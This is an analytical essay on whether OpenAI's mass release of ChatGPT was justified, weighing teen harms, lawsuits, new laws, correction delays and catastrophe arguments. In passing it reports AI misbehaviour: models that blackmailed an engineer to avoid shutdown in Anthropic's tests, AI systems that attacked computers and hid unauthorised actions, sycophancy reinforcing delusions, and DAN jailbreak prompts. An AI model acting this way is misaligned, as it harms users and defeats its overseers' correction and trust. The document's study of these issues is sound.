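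California has since passed a stronger law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after him. According to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*, it replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Companies must determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were children, and relying on users to state their own age is unlikely to be enough. Companies that admit children must assess the risks before release, turn off long-term memory by default and undergo independent audits. If a child seems to be in imminent danger, the operator must alert a linked parent or offer a direct way to reach a crisis line. The law also sets time limits for minors and has OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

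Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin that July, more than four and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Like SB 243, it defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants too.

New York followed on 28 October 2026 with a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court could order a company to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

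### Eight attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other customers ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and humanlike emotion to make people dependent.

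Unlike the families' suits, the states' suits rely largely on consumer protection law. Their central claim concerns what OpenAI said about its product, so the states may not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The cases are at an early stage, as is a similar suit that Florida filed in June.

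OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children and was still improving them. It said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with an average that low, a small number of teenagers could be talking to it for hours, and the lawsuits are about them.

### What the safeguards cost

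Age checks require personal information from people who have done nothing wrong. Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers can prove their age by giving a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and that OpenAI sees only a date of birth or an estimated age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state's new law requires companies to offer at least one way to verify age without government identification and to delete age data afterward.

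TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given the teenage version. Even a low error rate would affect many people. If OpenAI had 900 million adult users and misclassified 2% of them (both figures are invented), 18 million adults would lose access to some content until they proved their age. OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases makes such mistakes more common, but it also means fewer children are missed.

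When OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safeguards in September 2025, some adults also objected that they wanted to be treated like adults (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*). Routing a conversation to a different model can interrupt someone's exchange with a model they trust when they are most upset. Alerts to parents could save a life, but a teenager whose parents are the source of the distress may stop confiding in anyone.

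Character.AI's ban took away a source of comfort as well as a danger. Teenagers had less than four weeks' notice, and Replika's users had already shown how badly people can react to losing a companion. Some teenagers probably turned to friends, and others to apps with weaker safeguards. Nobody has published a study that follows users just under and just over 18 before and after November 2025, which would show whether the ban helped.

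### How long the corrections took

The table gives the earliest dates the evidence supports. It includes harms that families allege in lawsuits, although no court has decided what caused them. It counts any outside test of how chatbots handled the problem as an independent test, even if the safeguard did not exist yet.

| Harm | First public warning | First documented case | First safeguard | First independent test | What prompted the safeguard |
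|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility in long Bing chats | November 2022, if a user's apparent report is genuine | February 2023 | February 2023: limit on exchanges | February 2023, by reporters | Press and users |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | October 2023, about earlier models | April 2025 | April 2025: withdrawal of the update | October 2023, on earlier models | Users' public complaints |
| Dangerous replies to suicidal ChatGPT users | Early 2023, after the Belgian death | April 2025 | Early 2023: refusals. October 2025: update for long chats | 2023 | Not known for the refusals; press and a lawsuit for the update |
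| Agreement with delusions | August 2023 | April 2025 or later | October 2025: update to GPT-5 | 2025 | Probably press and lawsuits |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | February 2023, from Replika | November 2024, in OpenAI's survey | August 2025: break reminders and GPT-5 | 2026 | Probably OpenAI's own research |
| Harm to teenagers using ChatGPT | March 2023 | April 2025 | April 2023: age screen in Italy. September 2025: parental controls | July 2025 | A regulator, then a lawsuit |
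| Harm to teenagers using Character.AI | February 2023, from Replika | February 2024 | October 2024: crisis message. November 2025: end of open-ended chat | 2025 | A lawsuit, then press and regulators |
| False accusations by ChatGPT | November 2022, as a general fault | 2023 | By late 2024: block on some names | Late 2024, informally by users | Probably complaints |

Developers responded fastest when many people could see the fault and the company could undo it. Microsoft imposed a limit, and OpenAI restored an old version of GPT-4o four days after it began releasing the faulty one. Delusions affected fewer people and occurred in private, and OpenAI had no earlier version known to be safe. It released a dedicated fix for delusions 26 months after the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned about them.

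Technical difficulty doesn't explain the whole delay in adding safeguards for teenagers. ChatGPT got parental controls 171 days after Adam Raine died but only 34 days after his parents sued. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen’s Suicide* (2025) presents the controls as a response to the lawsuit. OpenAI said it had begun work on features for families earlier that year, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the idea. At its June 2025 rate of use, ChatGPT would have sent about 450 billion replies in those 171 days, compared with about 10 billion in the four days of the GPT-4o update. Very few of those replies went to a teenager in danger, but Christiano's formula counts every reply sent during the delay.

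OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm long before the first lawsuit over a user's death, and clinicians found real improvement in the model's replies. Psychiatric Times' opinion article *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025) therefore goes too far in suggesting that reforms made under pressure from the press and the courts might be a "sham exercise". OpenAI was also not especially slow by the standards of consumer technology. Instagram opened in 2010 and introduced parental supervision in 2022, whereas ChatGPT introduced it in less than three years.

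But the learn-while-weak argument requires more than responding faster than Instagram did. It assumes that developers correct failures quickly, which they did for conspicuous faults they could reverse but not for several of the faults that did the most serious harm. It also assumes that they fix problems while models are still weak. When Østergaard warned about delusions, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4. By the time the company released an update to address them, it was already selling GPT-5.

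## Could the same lessons have been learned without a mass release?

OpenAI could probably have discovered most of ChatGPT's harms with a few thousand volunteers and some patient testers. A public release gave better evidence of how common the harms were, but getting that evidence did not require hundreds of millions of users.

### What people had already warned about

People grew attached to chatbots long before anyone trained one on human feedback. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. (The Belgian man's chatbot was a different program with the same name.) In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He had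 not realised that such a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He seems to have meant the belief that ELIZA understood them, not psychosis. ELIZA was far weaker than GPT-3, so its effect on users was an early reason to doubt that a program must be capable to affect people strongly.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind made the warning more specific a year before ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) has a category for harms to users who trust a model too much or treat it as human. It covers psychological vulnerabilities and unsafe reliance, and mentions "companionship agents" as a likely product. In a later version of the list, reproduced in *The AI risk repository* (2024), DeepMind's researchers marked each harm as observed or anticipated. They listed worse performance for some languages and social groups as observed,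 but overreliance and manipulation through humanlike conversation as only anticipated.

So the public release turned some anticipated harms into observed ones. This was of some use, because DeepMind's list covered six broad areas, from hate speech to environmental damage, and developers could not tell from it which harms would be serious. But a developer can test for a harm once someone has named it, and a few people with a script are enough to test whether a chatbot goes along with a user's strange beliefs.

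### Ossoff's warning to Altman

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman alongside the AI critic Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, and about the advice My AI had given a supposed 13-year-old (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how he was thinking about children's use of ChatGPT. Altman said users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but that people "get around those safeguards all the time", so OpenAI tried to make the product safe for everybody. Ossoff replied that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their products to maximise engagement, including children's, and advised him to "get way ahead of this issue". Altman said OpenAI tried to design systems that "do not maximize for engagement".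 He said the company was so short of computer chips that "the less people use our products, the better", and that it did not depend on advertising.

Both of those reasons were about OpenAI's circumstances, which later changed. The company obtained many more chips, and in January 2026 it announced it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said it did not optimise for time spent and would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18. At the hearing, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising, Altman had answered "I wouldn't say never" and added that he liked subscriptions.

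When a customer on a flat subscription talks for an extra hour, the company pays for more computing power and earns nothing more, though it still wants that customer to renew. With advertisements, the extra hour can bring in money. OpenAI therefore has a reason to encourage heavy use that it mostly lacked in 2023, but that doesn't show it has done so. Advertising also can't explain the deaths and delusions in the 2025 lawsuits, because OpenAI was not yet selling ads.

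Ossoff was right to worry about children, even if engagement turns out to be only part of the explanation. OpenAI launched parental controls more than 28 months after he spoke, so a lack of warning did not cause the delay.

### What ordinary users revealed

Users did find things that OpenAI's testers had missed, including many ways around a refusal. Within weeks of the launch, people were asking ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules. They shared such prompts online and rewrote them when OpenAI blocked them. The computer scientist Xinyue Shen and colleagues later collected 1,405 of these prompts from the year after the launch. A small team of testers would have invented some of them, but a large group of users who compete with and copy one another will try more.

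OpenAI had already learned a similar lesson from its limited release of GPT-3. In its March 2022 account, OpenAI wrote that existing academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only bias about occupations. Others used multiple-choice questions, or prompts in a style that real customers seldom wrote, so OpenAI began building its own tests. OpenAI needed real users to find this out, but the developers on its API were enough.

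Testers could also miss harms that develop over long conversations. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on chatbots that people treat as human, argues that in many harmful cases each reply was warm and appropriate on its own, and that the harm came from the effect of the whole sequence on the user's beliefs and attachments. A tester who grades single replies will miss this. Microsoft said that its own testing of Bing would not typically find very long chats.

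A single tester can have a long conversation with a chatbot. Bing's chatbot could become confused after 15 questions, which a tester can ask in an evening, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful replies from ChatGPT in under two hours. Testers are less able to reproduce what happens when someone who is becoming ill talks to a chatbot for weeks. Actors or scripts can imitate the messages, but testers can't learn from them how the replies affect a real person.

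The lesson most likely to have required wide use is how many people would turn to ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using it for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. If that is right, the habit was growing, and no trial in 2022 could have measured how common it would become. OpenAI could still have predicted that some people would do this, since Replika users had been doing it for years.

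### Finding a harm and counting it

Learning how common a harm is takes much more data than discovering it, though defenders of early release often treat the two as the same. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. A developer who checks 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 failures, which means checking about 960,000 conversations.

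Producing that many conversations would not take many people. If 5,000 volunteers each had two a day, they would reach that number in just over three months.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Among 100,000 users, that would be about 150 people, with a sampling error of about 24 either way. Among a million users, which ChatGPT reached in five days, it would be 1,500, with an error of about 5%. So OpenAI had enough users for a rough estimate in December 2022, but it took nearly three years to look for these signs and publish its first estimate, in October 2025. The early users were not typical of the later ones, and the detection system makes mistakes that having more users would not fix.

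While access to GPT-3 was limited, OpenAI caught some misuse that was new to it and some that it had "anticipated but didn't expect to be so prevalent". Limited access therefore taught it how common some kinds of misuse were, as well as which kinds existed.

Very rare outcomes, however, can be studied only in a product with a mass audience. Detecting a 10% change in suicides, for example, would take about 18 million users in each group, as well as their medical records. But OpenAI has not published such a study, so the chance to run one is a weak justification for a mass release.

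### Five alternatives

OpenAI had several ways to learn from a weak model before it offered the model to everyone.

| Alternative | What it can teach | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | How bad a reply or a long conversation can get | What ordinary people ask for | Specialists' time; delay |
| Paid trial with consent | How use changes people, against a control group | Rare harms; children and people in crisis | Payment and ethical review; months of work |
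| Limited access | Misuse and common faults in real use | Harms to people who were not let in | Slower growth; fewer people benefit |
| Adult-only release | Almost everything a full release teaches about adults | Effects on teenagers | Age checks for everyone |
| Independent review before release | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Harms that reviewers don't ask about | Delay; an advantage for large companies |

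Expert testing depends on the experts knowing what to look for. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4, with outside help. That work made the model better at refusing harmful requests, but two years later OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy. It released the flattering GPT-4o update even though its testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI might have learned more from psychiatrists spending a week pretending to have delusions than from another month of general testing.

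In a paid trial, unlike in a public release, researchers can question people before and after and compare them with others. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long trial of this kind with volunteers, although it had no group without a chatbot. Researchers could have run a similar trial with GPT-3.5 in 2022. But they could not ethically have enrolled a suicidal 13-year-old, and deaths are too rare to expect one among a few thousand people.

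OpenAI had limited access to GPT-3 with a waiting list for its API, which it ended only once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. It could have opened a similar waiting list for ChatGPT to ordinary adults and admitted 100,000 of them at first. If the model had turned out to encourage delusions, the company would have had to warn 100,000 people rather than hundreds of millions. But people who join waiting lists tend to be enthusiasts, so OpenAI would have had to invite others as well.

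An adult-only release would not have protected the Belgian man, the man with bromide poisoning or Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, who were all adults. It would also have required better age checks than OpenAI's, which Altman admitted people evaded. But OpenAI would still have learned almost as much about adults, and the restriction might have prevented the cases that did most to turn lawmakers against the company.

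Marcus proposed the most demanding alternative, a safety review before wide release like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. A company would have to make a case that the benefits outweighed the harms, and independent scientists would check it. He told Senator John Kennedy that somebody needed to look at any product before it reached a hundred million people. He also wanted an agency that would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them, so his proposal allowed for problems that reviewers missed.

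Altman also supported licences and independent audits, but he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. The tests he had in mind included whether a model could copy itself and escape. A review of that kind would have passed GPT-4o without checking how it responded to a lonely teenager. But when Ossoff pressed him to define the threshold, he suggested the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both changed people's beliefs in later experiments, so the review might have covered them under that definition.

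None of the five would have been enough alone, but a company could have used them in order, with experts first, then paid volunteers, then a limited number of adults. This might have delayed the release by a year, a real loss for the people who got useful help from ChatGPT in that time. A competitor might also have launched first, which makes a review that applies to every company more attractive than restraint by one of them.

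### Did society need the release?

Developers had to learn, and so did the public and its institutions. When Senator Christopher Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release, Altman gave the argument from OpenAI's February essay that releasing models while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect" gave people and institutions "time to come to grips with this technology".

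Volunteers in a closed trial can tell a company what is wrong with its product, but they can't show a school how to set homework or a court how to deal with false citations. Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". DeepMind's list had been public for 17 months by then, and it had not led to a Senate hearing on chatbots. People give more attention to a product they have used than to a paper about one, and this is the best argument for a public release.

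Learning them through a mass release caused problems for other people, though. By 5 December 2022, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many were plausible but wrong. Teachers were soon receiving essays written by it. In February 2023 Raicu, in *ChatGPT and the Ethics of Deployment and Disclosure*, pointed out that OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by this. She thought it could have consulted teachers and students first, or waited until it had a better tool for identifying AI-written text.

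OpenAI's detection tool, released two months after ChatGPT, caught only 26% of AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by ChatGPT, a teacher using the tool at those rates would catch 52 of the 200 and accuse 72 honest students. Schools learned something from this, but they would have learned it with less trouble if OpenAI had told them six months in advance what was coming.

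Institutions also learned unevenly. Schools and programmers reacted within weeks because they could see the problem. Lawyers kept citing invented cases in court filings long after the first ones made the news. The first state law on companion chatbots to take effect, New York's, did so nearly three years after the launch. If society needed the time, it used much of that time to learn about cheating and made-up facts, and took much longer to notice what was happening in private conversations.

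OpenAI could have given the public something to react to without giving everyone an account. It could have published long, unflattering transcripts, let journalists and teachers use the model, and opened it to a limited group in each of several countries. Lawmakers would have given this less attention than they gave a product with 100 million users, but probably more than they had given a list of risks.

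### Did the lessons reach stronger models?

Early lessons are more useful if they still apply to later systems, and some do. While it was running GPT-3, OpenAI developed classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm, then used them to filter the training text for new models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more recent evidence. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the faults in the model the agents had worked on and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

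This is encouraging for faults that someone has already described and built a test for, but less so for unknown ones. A factor of 4.7 is also a small step in this field, where GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

Anthropic found a clear case of a lesson from chat assistants that did not carry over to agents. In 2025 it tested leading models in fictional dilemmas where they could use software tools, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Claude 4 and concluded that nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. That kind of RLHF had been sufficient when people mostly talked to the model, but not when it acted on its own.

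They first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they selected the examples with the model that scored answers during RLHF, the result was even worse, apparently because its scores were a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%.

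In the most interesting examples, it was a user who faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on a small set of these improved the test results as much as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a separate, broader audit. Training directly on test-like dilemmas improved the test results without making the model behave better in the audit, so a developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

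This result partly supports the learn-while-weak argument and partly weakens it. Kutasov and colleagues learned something from a weaker model that improved later ones, and Anthropic has used their methods in every main Claude model since Opus 4.5. But they experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they warned that the methods might become less effective as models become more capable. Their work also had little to do with mass release. They found the fault in invented scenarios and fixed it in the laboratory, before it had hurt a customer. A defender of early release could reply that customers' money paid for the laboratory. That is probably true, but a product sold only to adults or businesses would have raised money too.

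Other researchers at Anthropic are cautious about how broadly such fixes work. Jack Lindsey, a member of the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

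Some of the new problems could not have appeared in 2022. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The first ChatGPT could only write replies, so no number of users could have discovered this behavior. Developers, doctors and courts have learned about chatbots mainly by reading what the chatbots wrote. That may also be becoming less informative, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

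## Do everyday harms count against an argument about catastrophe?

Deaths and delusions among users cannot refute the claim that early release made a later catastrophe less likely. But they still count against early release, and nobody has measured whether it lowered the risk of catastrophe.

A defender of OpenAI can point out that the company claimed people could survive weak models' failures and learn from them, and never promised that no user would come to harm. Humanity can recover from dangerous diet plans, and even from some deaths, but not from extinction. If early release made extinction even slightly less likely, that benefit may have far outweighed serious everyday harm.

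### The expected-value defence

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the principle behind this reasoning. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger killed seven people, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

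Price was defending people who worry about catastrophe, not companies that release chatbots. But a defender of early release can turn his principle into a calculation. Let N be the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and H the number of deaths that early release caused. Let a be the amount by which the lessons lowered the chance of catastrophe, and b the amount by which the release raised it, for example by speeding up a race between companies. The expected number of lives saved, meaning the average over all the ways things could turn out, is:

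N × (a − b) − H

The table uses 8 billion for N and an invented 1,000 deaths for H.

| Lessons lower the chance by (a) | Release raises the chance by (b) | Expected lives saved, after subtracting 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 7,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | −200 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | −1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | −9,000 |

If release did not raise the risk of catastrophe, it would break even if its lessons cut the chance of one by one in 8 million, which seems a modest requirement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Even a reduction of one in a million, eight times the break-even figure, would remove only a 50,000th of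 that risk, and three years of experience with real users could easily have achieved that.

But b could just as easily be larger. Even by Christiano's low estimate, ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure). Losing one week would then add about 1.5 million expected deaths, nearly 200 times as many as a one-in-a-million reduction in that chance would prevent.

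No experiment could measure either number, because the catastrophe has never happened. Some people also count future generations, which makes N far larger and the deaths of today's users matter even less by comparison, but a larger N can't show whether a is bigger than b. Mass release should also get credit only for lessons that developers could not have learned from a smaller release, so a is smaller than the value of everything they learned.

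Price considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could forbid almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is a good answer about the overall risk, but one product launch may well have changed that risk by only a tiny amount. His principle also applies to the launch itself. If releasing a chatbot might start a dangerous race, the company should need strong evidence that it won't.

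### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics reject the comparison with catastrophe altogether. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, responded that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms already happening, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to be legally responsible for what their products write, and the people most affected to have a say.

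Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that AI companies' warnings of extinction misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also dismissed language models as unable to reason, which has not held up, since AI agents have beaten experienced researchers at removing known faults from models. But their objection doesn't depend on that claim. Even if the catastrophe is possible, almost any present harm will look small to a company that measures everything against it.

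Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about existential risk, showed others headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and showed a control group none. The existential risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than a catastrophe.

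In the second experiment, however, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. The public can probably worry about both existential risks and immediate harms, although participants had read only five headlines.

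OpenAI's history gives the critics better evidence than the experiments, which can't show how companies and regulators divide their time. The company had a team working on catastrophic threats by 2023, but in April 2025 it still had no test for sycophancy before release. Commercial pressure could also explain the gap, so this doesn't prove that work on catastrophe displaced work on users' safety. But a test for sycophancy would have taken few resources, and a company more worried about its current users would probably have had one.

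Price replies to such critics that people should care about both sorts of risk, since the same institutions have to govern both. California, for example, has one law on catastrophic risks and others on companion chatbots. His answer is a good reply to the claim that nobody should discuss catastrophe, but it also means that a company can't excuse neglecting its users by saying it was focused on the risk of extinction.

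### Consent

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi raised a different objection in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He imagined a drug company announcing that it would deal with a drug's safety problems by selling it to everyone and improving it gradually. Nobody would accept this from a drug company, he argued, so AI companies should also have to test their products on informed volunteers first.

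People in a drug trial know they are in one and have heard about the main risks. Researchers monitor them, and someone can stop the trial if it goes badly. OpenAI told ChatGPT's early users that the product was a research preview and warned them about wrong answers, so an adult who relied on an invented fact had at least some notice. But nobody warned users that a long conversation might reinforce a delusion. Children and people who were already losing touch with reality could not give informed consent, and nobody asked bystanders such as Suzanne Adams for theirs.

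A defender can reply that people buy many products without joining a clinical trial, and that keeping chatbots from the public would have been hard. United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* calls the release of generative AI one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in history, but concedes that complete restriction was not feasible. Open-source models would have reached the public anyway, and restriction would have denied people benefits such as tools for disabled users.

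These are good reasons not to ban chatbots, but OpenAI could have released one and still warned users that it might agree with false beliefs, and checked their ages before letting them in. The objection about consent is therefore much stronger for children and bystanders than for a healthy adult who asked ChatGPT to write a cover letter.

### What users gained

Mizrahi's comparison also leaves out how much most users benefited. A volunteer in an early drug trial may not benefit at all, whereas ChatGPT was useful from the first day, and most people used it for free.

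Economists have tried to put a value on this by asking people how much money they would want for giving up a product, which measures what it is worth to them beyond its price. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* asks whether people would go without all generative AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for sums such as $10, $100 or $200. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to representative samples of American adults.

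| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to a user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value to a user, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

According to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from it in the US. In *Competition in Generative AI* (2026), Egan, Russel and colleagues found that only about 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026. They expect competition to let consumers keep a large share of the benefit unless some companies' models become much better than others.

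Developers gained from the assistants, but so did the users who took the risks. American agencies typically value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. At $10 million each, the $97 billion in benefits in 2024 is worth as much as preventing 9,700 deaths. By that standard, the benefits that year probably far outweighed the deaths, although nobody knows how many people died.

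These figures should be treated with some caution. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for $11.40 or less, but the average was about eleven times that, so a minority of users account for most of the value. The method also counts emotional dependence as a benefit, because someone who cannot bear to lose a chatbot will ask for a lot of money. And people may not know how a product affects them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who accepted $40 a week to give up AI became less lonely, which they may not have considered when they agreed to the price.

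The benefits were also unevenly spread. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which households that adopted ChatGPT spent more of their online time on leisure, apparently because they finished practical tasks faster. The households that missed these benefits tended to be older and poorer.

A large total benefit can also be unfairly distributed. Millions of people saved some time, while a few families lost a child. Societies accept a similar trade-off with vaccines, which very occasionally injure someone while protecting everyone else, and several countries have funds that compensate the injured without making them prove negligence. OpenAI could have offered something similar if it believed its users were taking a risk for humanity's benefit, but families have had to sue instead.

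The value of chatbots is a good defence of releasing them, but it does little to justify leaving out safeguards, because adults would have found ChatGPT just as useful if it had launched with parental controls.

### When small harms add up

The expected-value defence treats everyday harm and catastrophe as separate, and accepts some everyday harm to avoid catastrophe. Some researchers think everyday harm can lead to catastrophe. Christiano himself had warned that a low-stakes situation could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces".

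*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, different AI systems cause limited damage in different parts of society. The damage spreads and interacts, and each new problem leaves society less able to correct the next. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

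Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and countries that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent.

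Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests largely because they depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens reasonably content. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to listen to them. No AI system would have to seize power, because businesses and governments would hand over decisions to AI one at a time, wherever it did the job better.

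These theories fit some of the harms since 2022 better than others. A suicide or a case of bromide poisoning is a tragedy, but it doesn't make the next one harder to prevent, and may make it easier. The theories fit attachment better, because if enough people love a product, its maker and the government will find it harder to correct. Kulveit and colleagues mention people who are trying to reduce the stigma around intense relationships with AI, and GPT-4o's users got OpenAI to restore it. Competitive pressure could also accumulate, if each company uses another's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

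Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, when in reality people notice and fight back. This criticism is slightly too strong for Kasirzadeh, who does mention feedback that keeps a problem in check and leaves open how to tell when it is about to fail. But the response to chatbots gives Jedlička some support. Families sued, states passed laws, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to teenagers. That resistance mostly followed shocking cases, though, and people may not organise against a harm that each of them barely feels.

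### Accumulating or contained?

In a simple model, the long-run damage from chatbots depends on how much of it goes unrepaired. Suppose chatbots add 10 units of damage to society each year, while people and institutions repair some of the existing damage. If half of the old damage remains after each year, the total levels off at 20. If 90% remains, it levels off at 100. If all of it remains, the total grows by 10 every year without limit. Kasirzadeh fears that the share that remains will rise as the damage builds up.

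Researchers need to know how well people and institutions recover, as well as how many new harms occur each year, because the same yearly count is compatible with all three outcomes.

| What to measure | Sign that the harm is contained | Sign that it is accumulating | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery when people stop using AI | They return to how they were | The effects persist | Loneliness fell within two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment |
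| Harm per conversation | It falls as safeguards improve | It rises | Mostly in companies' private data |
| Correction delay | Each fault takes less time to fix | Fixes take longer as companies gain influence | No clear trend: days for flattery, 26 months for delusions |
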